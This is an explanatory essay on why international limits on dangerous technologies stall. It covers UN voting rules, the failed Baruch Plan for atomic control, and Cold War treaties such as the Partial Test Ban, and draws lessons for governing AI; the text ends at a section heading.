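# Why international agreements on dangerous technologies stall: major-power rivalry and the UN's agenda, from atomic energy to AI

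## How states place a technology under international limits

International limits on a technology are rules that governments agree on for what they, and the companies and laboratories on their territory, may build, test, own or use. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all come under such rules. The strongest limits are treaties and protocols, which are legally binding on the states that join them. Declarations and sets of principles are not binding, though governments may still find them awkward to ignore. Because no world legislature can impose a limit on an unwilling state, each limit depends on the consent of states, particularly the major powers, which are those with the largest militaries and the lead in the technology concerned. For artificial intelligence (AI), these are chiefly the United States and China.

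States have tried to place technologies under international limits since the United Nations was founded. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, adopted on 24 January 1946, dealt with disarmament and created the UN Atomic Energy Commission (Cartagena, 2019, *Mandate and Working Methods in the Conference on Disarmament*). Many attempts since then have stalled. Some never got beyond a speech, while others produced a treaty that many states have signed but that has no legal force. Where an attempt stalls depends a good deal on which body handles it and how many states it takes to block a decision there.

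### Who decides, and by what vote

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects. Any participating state, whatever its size, can therefore block a decision alone, which it could not do in a majority vote. In the UN Security Council, only the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have a veto, which lets each of them block a substantive decision.

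| Body | What it can decide | Vote needed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly (all 193 UN members) | Its own agenda and budget; recommendations to states; new UN bodies and their tasks | Majority of votes cast; two-thirds on "important questions" | Half of those voting, or just over a third on important questions |
| First Committee (same members) | Draft resolutions on disarmament and security, for the Assembly to vote on | Majority of votes cast | Half of those voting |
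| Security Council (15 members) | Decisions that bind all UN members, including sanctions and force | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | Any permanent member, or any seven members together |
| Conference on Disarmament (65 members) | Its own agenda, negotiating mandates and treaty texts | Consensus | Any member |
| Review conference (the parties to one treaty) | An assessment of how the treaty is working; recommendations to the parties | Depends on the treaty; often consensus in practice | Often any party |

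The UN General Assembly has the widest membership but little power to compel states. Under the United Nations Charter, it may discuss and make recommendations on almost any international question, including disarmament, but states have no legal duty to follow those recommendations. A resolution can also pass without broad support, because abstentions do not count as votes under the Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*. If 60 members vote for a resolution, 30 vote against and the other 103 abstain, it passes with the support of less than a third of the membership, even when a two-thirds majority is required.

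That two-thirds rule covers budgetary questions and recommendations on international peace and security. A draft resolution can therefore win a simple majority in the First Committee (Disarmament and International Security) and still fail in the full Assembly. United Nations lawyers, asked about a vote on where the Assembly should meet, advised that members could also decide by simple majority to require two-thirds.

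The Security Council is the only one of the five bodies whose decisions bind states that voted against them or were not members. Article 26 of the Charter also makes it responsible for drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments. These formal powers make it the natural body to control a dangerous technology, but it can act only if none of its five permanent members uses its veto, and those five have usually been among the leaders in the technology at issue.

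The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the standing forum for negotiating arms treaties among many states. It grew out of a committee that France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to set up in 1959, and Cartagena argues that it is still a body the UN recognises rather than a UN organ. The UN General Assembly can send it recommendations and receives its annual report but cannot give it orders. A special session of the Assembly in 1978 endorsed this division of labour, with large bodies open to all states for deliberation and a small one, including all the nuclear-weapon states, for negotiation. The rules of procedure of the Conference on Disarmament (2003) require consensus for both its work and its decisions, including any decision to change that requirement.

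Once a treaty is in force, its parties meet at review conferences, typically every five years, to judge how it is working. Voting rules vary from treaty to treaty. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention held their third review conference in April 2013 under the *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013) of the OPCW, the organisation that administers the convention. Article VIII asks the parties to seek consensus on matters of substance, but allows a two-thirds vote after a day's delay if they cannot reach it. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, by custom seek consensus on a final document, so any one of them can block it. A review conference usually cannot add new duties on its own authority, because new duties require an amendment or a further treaty, which states must then ratify.

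### On the agenda, but without a mandate

Agenda-setting is how a subject gains formal discussion time, a sponsor and a mandate in an international body. The early steps are easy in the UN General Assembly, where any member state, the Secretary-General and the other main UN organs can propose items. The sponsor attaches an explanatory memorandum and, if possible, a draft resolution. The Secretary-General circulates a provisional agenda at least 60 days before the yearly session opens in September, and states can request supplementary items until 30 days before the opening. After that, an item must be both important and urgent, and a majority must vote to add it.

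The proposal then goes to the General Committee, a steering group of 28 made up of the Assembly's president, its 21 vice-presidents and the chairs of its six main committees. This group recommends that the Assembly include the item, reject it or defer it to a later session, and may debate the substance only where it bears on that choice. The five permanent members of the Security Council each hold a vice-presidency, but they have no veto in the General Committee. The full Assembly decides by majority, after hearing at most three speakers on each side if anyone wants a debate. If it includes the item, it refers it to a committee. Committees cannot add new items themselves, so a subject reaches the First Committee's agenda only if someone has proposed it to the Assembly.

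Opponents who fail to keep an item off the agenda can still try to prevent a vote on it. Any delegate may move to adjourn the debate, and members vote on that motion immediately after two speeches for it and two against. A bare majority can therefore shelve a text without anyone having to vote against its contents. Opponents can also use the rules on spending. A committee may not recommend a resolution that involves spending without a cost estimate from the Secretary-General, and the Assembly's budget committee must have a chance to comment before the final vote.

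The sponsor of an agenda item gets a debate, very often a resolution, perhaps a request for a report, and the chance to raise the item again next year. States highly value the right to propose items. In the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Revitalization* (2025), delegates urged one another to submit fewer and shorter resolutions while reserving every state's "sovereign right" to propose agenda items. They also acknowledged that many resolutions come back in substantially the same form. An item can stay on the agenda this way for decades without states negotiating anything.

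Negotiation needs a mandate, an agreed text that sets out what a body or expert group may discuss or negotiate, and by when. A group with a mandate to "consider" a danger can finish its work with a report, so even a state that wants no treaty can support it. A mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument commits the participants to work on a text, but not to accept it.

The UN General Assembly can create a negotiating body by vote. It seldom drafts treaties in its own main committees because it concluded long ago that they are too large for the job. The new body follows the committee rules, including majority voting, unless the Assembly or the body itself decides otherwise. States that care about the outcome therefore fight over the decision-making rule before talks begin, since a switch to consensus would let any participant block the result.

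Moving from discussion to negotiation is much harder at the Conference on Disarmament. Any member may raise any relevant subject in a plenary meeting, but the members must agree by consensus on an agenda each year, then on a programme of work, and also on the mandate of any group that is to negotiate. An agreement reached one year does not carry over to the next. The Conference had two committees at work in 1998 and could not re-establish them in 1999, according to UN Geneva's *Adoption of the Programme of Work of the Conference on Disarmament* (2009), and it did not agree on another programme until 2009. That programme did not move forward either. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on Disarmament*, an overview by a group that monitors the talks, none has since 1996.

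### From a text to a working treaty

Once talks begin in a consensus body, any participant can block a draft by rejecting it or by proposing changes until time runs out. Supporters can then take the text to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt it and open it for signature, or negotiate outside the established bodies with only the willing states. Cartagena attributes the growth of such alternative forums to the deadlock in Geneva. Both routes produce a treaty that the objecting states have not agreed to.

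Adopting a treaty only settles its wording. A government then signs the treaty to signal that it intends to join, and later ratifies it to become bound by it. Each country ratifies according to its own constitution; in the United States, for instance, two-thirds of the senators present must consent. Opposition at this stage may well be domestic, coming from a legislature, a ministry, or an industry with allies in either. Treaties also specify how many states must ratify them before they take effect, and sometimes which ones. The UN Charter took effect only after the five future permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. Naming particular states prevents a treaty from taking effect without the countries that matter most, but it also lets any one of them delay it indefinitely.

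Once a treaty is in force, the parties need to verify that the others are complying, through inspections, sensors, declarations of stocks and facilities, and other means. If a party cheats, the others can protest, retaliate, withdraw or go to the Security Council, which may order sanctions or authorise force. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over this use of the veto in the talks on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

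A majority of states can put a subject on the agenda and go on to adopt a treaty text over a major power's objections, but it cannot make that power ratify the treaty. An unwilling major power can therefore choose when to resist. Obstructing early is not always the easiest option, and that power may instead let the treaty go ahead and not join.

### Rivalry or inattention

There are two common explanations for why attempts to limit a technology stall. One is that competing powers refuse limits that might take away an advantage, or that they suspect the other side would evade. The other is that UN bodies give their time and mandates to other matters, so nobody does the work that might have led to an agreement. More UN meetings will not help much if the obstacle is rivalry, but a determined sponsor and a good mandate might help if it is inattention.

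Evidence that rivalry stalls agreements would include objections from states that lead in the technology or are catching up fast, and disputes over clauses that would freeze one side's position relative to the other. The evidence would be stronger if governments changed their minds about a limit as their own technical standing changed, or if talks failed despite having a sponsor, a mandate and plenty of time. Agreements between hostile powers are evidence against this explanation, and the more the parties gave up, the stronger that evidence is. If neither side wanted what it renounced, the agreement does not show that rivalry can be overcome.

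The agenda explanation would be supported by subjects that stalled with no sponsor, no mandate and little or no meeting time, even though no major power opposed them. Progress soon after a subject gained those things would strengthen the case. The case would be weaker if the Assembly passed a resolution on a subject every year by a large majority and no treaty ever followed.

The effects of rivalry can look like inattention, though the voting rules help somewhat in telling them apart. No single state can keep an item off the General Assembly's agenda, so if a subject is missing there, the most likely reason is that no government thought it worth proposing (though a powerful state can press potential sponsors in private and leave little trace). At the Conference on Disarmament, one state's refusal may be the only reason a mandate is missing, so an empty programme is not evidence of a lack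 of interest.

The Conference's procedures may also contribute to its paralysis. Cartagena thinks analysts have neglected them in favour of the substance of the disputes, and he asks how much they matter. But the rules persist because states keep them. Reaching Critical Will's *CD discusses revitalisation efforts* reports that when members discussed reform in 2013, Pakistan, Russia, Iran, India, Algeria and the United States, several of them rivals, all raised concerns about reinterpreting the consensus rule. Many also pointed out that the Conference had negotiated treaties under the same rule in the past. The rule alone therefore cannot explain why the results changed, although it does allow a single state to block agreement.

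Weak verification, domestic politics and commercial interest could also explain why agreements stall. If verification were the obstacle, the parties would accept a limit in principle but fail to agree on inspections, or on whether inspection could work at all. This is especially likely for dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military or harmful uses, because the permitted activity can look much like the forbidden one. If domestic politics were the obstacle, governments would sign treaties that legislatures then did not ratify or a new administration abandoned. Commercial interest is probably the hardest to detect, since governments can present an industry's objections as concern for innovation, development or national security. These causes overlap with rivalry and with each other. A government that trusted its competitor would accept weaker inspections, and one that feared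 losing a technological race would listen more readily to the companies developing the technology.

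## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1944–1952

Atomic energy was the first technology that governments tried to control internationally through the UN. The attempt failed despite a powerful sponsor, a clear mandate and two years of steady meetings.

### From Bohr's warnings to a UN commission

Proposals for international control predate the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and the American president, Franklin Roosevelt, that August. He suggested to both that the United States tell the Soviet Union about its bomb project and open talks on control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he predicted an arms race and called for a full exchange of scientific information, but he gave no details on inspection or on what would happen to existing plants and weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control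 of Powerful Technology*, a study of these years written with AI in mind, recount that Bohr left the meeting believing he had influenced Roosevelt, but the only clear effect was that Roosevelt now thought Bohr might be a security risk.

American officials soon came to similar ideas on their own. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. By November 1945 Bush had worked out a plan in which states would first share basic science, then accept UN inspection while gradually exchanging industrial know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Secretary of State James Byrnes had earlier taken a harder line, but he adopted a version of this plan after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow.

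Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow in December 1945, and Joseph Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy. Byrnes had left out key passages on the stages, which upset President Harry Truman, and he later had to restore them. The order of the stages was therefore contentious in Washington before the two governments began to negotiate over it.

The General Assembly, which then had 51 members, set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. The commission was to make specific proposals for exchanging basic scientific information, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons, and using inspection and other means to protect states that complied. Its members were the eleven members of the Security Council, plus Canada when it was not on the Council. It reported to the Security Council, as the Soviet Union had insisted, so each permanent member could veto the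 result.

### Ownership instead of inspection

Byrnes also set up a committee in January 1946 under Dean Acheson, his under-secretary, to work out what the United States should propose. The committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, did much to shape its thinking. The group first met on 23 January, toured the plants at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and finished its report in March. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, set out the most detailed American scheme of the period.

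The consultants did not think that inspection alone could work. Even if every state renounced atomic weapons and opened its peaceful plants to inspectors, governments would still own plants that they could easily turn to making bomb material, and inspectors would have to judge each government's intentions for them. The consultants concluded that no such plant should be left in national hands, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986), a memoir by Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation.

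American military planners shared the premise but drew a different conclusion. A paper in the State Department's published record, written for the Joint Chiefs of Staff before Congress had settled on a domestic atomic law, warned that industrial use of atomic energy would bring any nation close to being able to build the bomb. It advised that industrial know-how be considered as sensitive as the bomb's own secrets, and said that "no realistic system of inspection and control" was yet apparent.

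The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own all uranium and other fissionable raw materials, operate the mines and refineries, and produce the concentrated material that bombs and reactors use. It would have a monopoly on every activity with a military application, and would do its own research, including on explosives. States could keep research and power plants that the consultants considered safe, under the Authority's licence and inspection. The monopoly would make inspection simpler, because a uranium mine in national hands would be a violation in itself, whatever its stated purpose.

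An international body would still have to put its plants in some country, and that country's government could seize them. The consultants proposed spreading the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far ahead of its rivals if the Authority or the UN itself broke down. They did not say which countries would host the plants.

The United States would have given up its lead in stages over several years, first sharing technical know-how, then handing over its installations and fissile material, and finally its military laboratories and finished weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that this would hasten the end of the American monopoly, but argued that the monopoly would end anyway, so the main loss would be time.

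Two parts of the scheme were weak. First, the consultants hoped to make reactor fuel useless for bombs by mixing in another isotope, which they called denaturing. They conceded that a state with enough skill and equipment could undo it, and other scientists quickly objected that the idea was impractical. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, assembled leading scientists from it to examine the question, and on 9 April the government issued a statement on their conference (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Denaturing has not proved workable since. Second, the consultants left open whether the UN would keep the American bombs or destroy them, and when the United States would stop making more. Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate, because each option had strong supporters.

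### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch took the Acheson-Lilienthal Report as his basis and made several changes before he spoke to the commission on 14 June 1946:

- He removed the veto on atomic matters, including decisions on punishment.
- He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, with atomic attack among the possibilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.
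- He left most mining and refining to private industry. The Authority would own or manage only activities that were potentially dangerous to world security, and would license or inspect the rest.
- He insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe count this among his central provisions, though Goldschmidt traces a worldwide uranium survey back to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, so Baruch may have hardened this point rather than invented it.

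Baruch seems to have had several motives. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he may also have wanted to protect private companies and limit the American loss if the Soviet Union cheated. The veto clause drew the most attention. Time's *Faces to the Sun*, an article from the days after the speech, reported warm applause in the hall but much private criticism of the clause from delegates, who called it "unrealistic".

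### Who would have to move first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the American order. Its main points, which the US ambassador in Moscow cabled to Washington three days later, were a ban on making and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks (Smith, 1946). The Soviet Union added an inspection scheme in June 1947, but still put the ban and the destruction of stocks first.

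| Step | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 | Soviet additions, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | A survey of uranium resources and the start of international control | A convention banning atomic weapons | The same convention, which must be in force before control begins |
| American bombs | Production stops once control is working; disposal follows under the treaty | States destroy all bombs within three months of the convention taking effect | No change |
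| Inspection | The Authority inspects worldwide, including for hidden mines and plants | No international inspectors; a committee under the Security Council oversees compliance | International inspectors visit declared mines and plants periodically, and investigate suspected violations |
| Ownership | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants | States own everything | States own everything |
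| Enforcement | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | National laws, passed within six months; the veto stays | Inspectors recommend measures to the Security Council; the veto stays |

The first step in the American plan, a survey, would have hurt the Soviet Union most. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked away after the survey, having gained sensitive information and lost little.

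Inspection also posed a military danger. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy about the locations of its plants to protect them from American bombers, and inspectors would have recorded those locations. American planners had great trouble finding targets in the late 1940s, and a survey of Soviet mines and plants would have given them many. Some prominent Americans, including the air force generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, argued during these years for striking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The government never adopted the idea, but Soviet leaders could hardly have counted on that in 1946.

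The United States would have taken a risk as soon as it shared know-how. In 1946, Soviet engineers were struggling with their first experimental reactor and with large-scale uranium separation. Even the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history published by the American government in August 1945, helped them. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of it in Russian. Detailed technical help through the Authority would presumably have helped far more. The talks might also have revealed how few bombs the United States had, about half a dozen in mid-1946 by Goldschmidt's count.

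Disarmament was the most dangerous step for Washington, and the Soviet plan put it first. The United States was bringing its troops home and relied on the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. Gromyko's first plan would have required it to destroy its bombs within months, with each government policing its own compliance. Goldschmidt calls this unilateral American disarmament. The American plan put disarmament last. For years before that step, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory, while nothing in the published plan would have stopped American factories from making bombs. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's external affairs minister, quotes Baruch's wording, under which manufacture would stop once an adequate system of control had been "put into effective operation".

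Goldschmidt argues that the United States had so few bombs in 1946 that it could not have concealed a significant number even if it had wanted to. The small stockpile might therefore have helped negotiations, because American disarmament was more practical to check then than it would be for any later stockpile of thousands. But the small stockpile would not have eased the worry that the Soviet Union might build a first bomb in secret.

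Baruch was probably wrong to insist on removing the veto over enforcement. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, so a Security Council vote would make little difference. But Moscow cared a great deal about the veto, which had been a condition of Soviet membership in the UN. The commission's other members, apart from Poland, leaned towards the United States, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in practice be an American one. By then Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was vital that he had little room to compromise.

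### From the vote to the end of the commission

The talks of autumn 1946 went better at first than these positions suggested. Technical experts from both sides agreed that control was technically feasible, and the delegates looked for compromises on management, stages and the veto. Meanwhile the Soviet leadership began to worry about how its position looked. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, documents this concern with cables from Stalin's files. On 12 October Skobel'tsyn wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and Lavrentii Beria that the Soviet Union was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later.

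That concession made a general agreement possible elsewhere in the UN. On 14 December the Assembly's First Committee unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments, based on an American draft with most of Molotov's changes. The resolution urged the Security Council to speed up its work on atomic weapons but left the order of the steps unsettled. Such an agreement was fairly easy to reach because neither government had to give anything up to vote for it.

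Baruch wanted a clear answer on his plan and, with Truman's backing, forced a vote. On 30 December the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune, in a story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called it a "historic agreement" and added in its headline that Gromyko would probably oppose the report in the Security Council. He could veto it there, so the majority had no way to enforce it. Baruch resigned soon afterwards.

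Neither country slowed its programme during the negotiations. The first Soviet reactor started up six days before the vote. In July 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, and in January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *International Control*, concludes that the Baruch Plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

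In March 1947 the Security Council nevertheless asked the commission to continue its work, and Western diplomats spent months on the details of an agency that the Soviet Union had no intention of accepting. Many sessions dealt with whether the agency should own uranium still in the ground. The delegates decided that the state should keep ownership until the uranium was mined.

Gromyko made a more substantial proposal on 11 June 1947. An International Control Commission with an international staff would have access to mines, plants and stocks, weigh and analyse material, check national accounts and conduct special investigations when it suspected a violation. Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris the next day that the odds of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But the ban on weapons still had to take effect before the commission could begin this work.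 Inspectors would also have visited only periodically, because the Soviet delegate argued that continuous inspection would amount to management.

The majority discussed the proposals at only a few meetings and rejected them on 5 April 1948, by nine votes to two. Goldschmidt helped draft the reasons with colleagues from Canada, China and the United Kingdom. They wrote that periodic inspection would not prevent diversion, and that no country could be expected to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that others would not make them. A New Zealand parliamentary paper records the Soviet complaint that the United States had called inspection the best method of control until the Soviet Union proposed it, and had then called it insufficient.

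On 17 May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the commission reported an impasse. A month later, according to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegate to the Security Council still described the commission's task as one part of a general reduction in armaments, which had to include a ban on atomic weapons. Moscow also thought a Western idea for production quotas useless without a ban, according to a November 1948 directive to Soviet diplomats summarised in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the commission and passed its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

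### Whether a deal was possible

The effort failed despite receiving plenty of attention. The General Assembly made atomic energy the subject of its first resolution. The commission had a mandate to make proposals, the membership it needed and ample time, and the Security Council sent it back to work when its talks stalled. Stalin personally approved wording for the Soviet delegation. The 1947 Soviet plan did get little discussion, but that was because the majority had already committed to a different plan.

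Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials saw the bomb as diplomatic leverage and as their main defence against a Soviet invasion of Europe. They also expected to keep the monopoly for years, partly because Groves and others believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, so they did not much fear an arms race. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, a problem that recurs in later arms control between rivals. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda by mid-1946.

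Better organisation would probably not have changed this. Bush did complain in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized", and the domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme made matters worse by absorbing the scientists' energy and splitting opinion on international control along party lines. This confusion might explain a bad proposal, but it is less convincing as a reason why Stalin would have refused a good one.

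Some historians take a harsher view of the American offer. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, argues that Baruch deliberately designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". That claim is hard to reconcile with the months of serious work behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, but more plausible for the changes Baruch made to it. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that his motives were instead vanity, caution and sympathy for business. The practical difference may be small, because they also think Baruch and his team would have accepted only a deal that required the United States to give up nothing substantial.

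Others think a deal may have been possible. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course". Goldschmidt, writing as a participant, wonders whether the majority missed a unique chance in 1947. He does not believe that either power would have renounced the bomb by 1948, but he thinks serious talks on the Soviet proposals might have led, before the hydrogen bomb arrived, to a treaty that left two powers with small arsenals. The inspection that he and his colleagues had dismissed was close to what over a hundred states without nuclear weapons accepted decades later.

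Goldschmidt weakens his own case, though, by allowing that Moscow may have offered inspection because it was sure the West would reject the condition attached. A US government chronology in the ICAAD collection goes further and describes the 1946 plan as "in essence" the Soviet position in the years that followed, which plays down the change of June 1947. Holloway similarly argues from the cables that Stalin and Molotov took care over their proposals, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

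On present evidence, the pessimists have the stronger case about full disarmament. Goldschmidt's more modest idea, inspection combined with small arsenals, is harder to rule out because the majority never explored it. Evidence of Soviet thinking remains limited, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they rely mostly on American material. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock to the decision-makers might have changed the outcome. That warning is somewhat at odds with the view that the failure was overdetermined, unless the shock is as large as Stalin's death.

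### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe therefore put less weight on the outcome than on how people behaved along the way. They draw nine lessons for anyone trying to govern a powerful technology:

1. Radical proposals can become official policy in the right circumstances. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States was formally offering to give up the bomb.
2. People support or oppose control for different reasons, even when they are on the same side.
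3. Support from realists, who think in terms of power and national interest, is possible and may be necessary.
4. Secrecy and security will be central. Much of the American public believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal, and scientists failed to persuade it otherwise.
5. Public opinion will probably have a strong influence on the debate.
6. Technical experts can shape policy, although opponents may call them naive. Oppenheimer did much to shape the American plan, but he made a poor impression on Truman, who afterwards kept him away from policy.
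7. Governments muddle through. When Stimson presented his ideas on control in September 1945, some of his colleagues thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.
8. A workable scheme is difficult to agree on, even in a good political atmosphere.
9. Trying to cooperate has costs of its own. Byrnes offended Britain and France by bargaining directly with Moscow.

The study later adds that even preventive war can gain support, and mentions that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, was among those who called for threatening it.

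They are equally clear that nuclear technology is an imperfect guide to AI. The differences they list between the technologies mostly make control of AI look harder:

| | Nuclear technology in its first years | AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe saw it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Closely guarded, although the basic science was known | More public, international and widely held |
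| Economic role | Uncertain, with few sites | Already large and worldwide, with lower barriers to entry |
| Visibility of the danger | Fairly easy to understand | Accident risks are subtle or can seem fantastic |
| Safety | Accidents are probably easier to manage | Systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments, and the supply chain is easier to control | Harder to check from outside, and controls disrupt more of industry |
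| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can retaliate after an attack | No obvious plateau |

Two of these bear directly on the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme, and therefore on current proposals for a "Baruch Plan for AI". The consultants could start with control of uranium mines because every bomb needed uranium or something made from it, and few countries had any large plants to hand over. An equivalent authority for AI would need to control an input that is as essential and as hard to hide, and it would have to take over or supervise businesses that already make money. Strategic value matters for the last stage of such a plan. A state that can already retaliate gains less from another thousand warheads, but a government that expects each advance in AI to bring a further advantage has no natural point at which to stop.

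The historical setting was different too. Delegates in 1946 had just come through a world war and had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, whereas a future technology may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide. That experience helped put control on the agenda but was not enough to produce an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union, however, had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that relations between the great powers were less zero-sum, and that their governments and publics were better informed about one another. Governments can undo this difference more easily than any other on their list.

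## What the Cold War rivals could agree on, 1953–1991

The rivalry that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan continued after Stalin's death in March 1953. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but between 1963 and 1991 they also signed a series of arms treaties, so rivalry alone does not rule out agreement. Most of these treaties required the two governments to reveal far less to each other than the Baruch Plan would have.

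Moscow at first turned down nearly every proposal that involved foreign observers. In 1955 it rejected President Dwight Eisenhower's Open Skies plan, under which each side would have flown over the other's territory, because it regarded the flights as spying. In 1957 it rejected his proposals to ban nuclear tests and the production of bomb material, with inspections to verify both bans. But in 1959 it accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty. It had few military secrets in Antarctica, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), take its acceptance as a sign that the other refusals did not come from ideology or unfamiliarity with inspections.

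Four agreements with wider effects followed:

| Agreement | What it limited | How states checked compliance | What the major powers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Their own instruments, with no inspections | Underground tests, and all their weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | International inspections of civilian nuclear plants in states without the bomb | Their arsenals, with no duty to accept inspections |
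| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making, stockpiling and transferring biological weapons | No inspections; complaints go to the Security Council | Defensive research, and a veto over complaints |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile defences, and launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other intelligence | Bombers, and the freedom to put more warheads on each missile |

### A test ban without inspectors

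Fallout kept nuclear testing on the international agenda. Radioactive debris from an American test in 1954 sickened several Japanese fishermen and probably killed one. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a ban on all tests, and from 1958 to 1961 the nuclear powers largely suspended theirs, according to the encyclopedia article *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*. They then resumed testing, with a record 178 tests in 1962.

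The governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish explosions from earthquakes, so the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union argued that compulsory visits would amount to espionage because they would reveal information unrelated to the ban. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told President John Kennedy that he might accept two or three visits a year. The United States insisted on at least seven, according to the encyclopedia article *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Talks resumed in January 1963 and deadlocked at once. They then moved to an 18-nation committee in Geneva, which also reached an impasse, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

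Negotiators avoided the need for inspectors by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each government could use its own instruments to detect explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In late May, 34 American senators proposed a resolution supporting a partial ban. The three governments met in July and signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*. An underground test still breaks the treaty if its debris crosses the testing state's borders.

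The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably helped as well. Afterward, Kennedy and Khrushchev began writing to each other privately about a test ban, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A draft of a partial ban without inspections had existed before Khrushchev made his offer that December. Easy monitoring can explain why this version was acceptable, but not why agreement took until the summer of 1963.

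Neither power gave up much under the treaty. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. France and China, which were still developing their arsenals, did not sign.

### Inspections for states without the bomb

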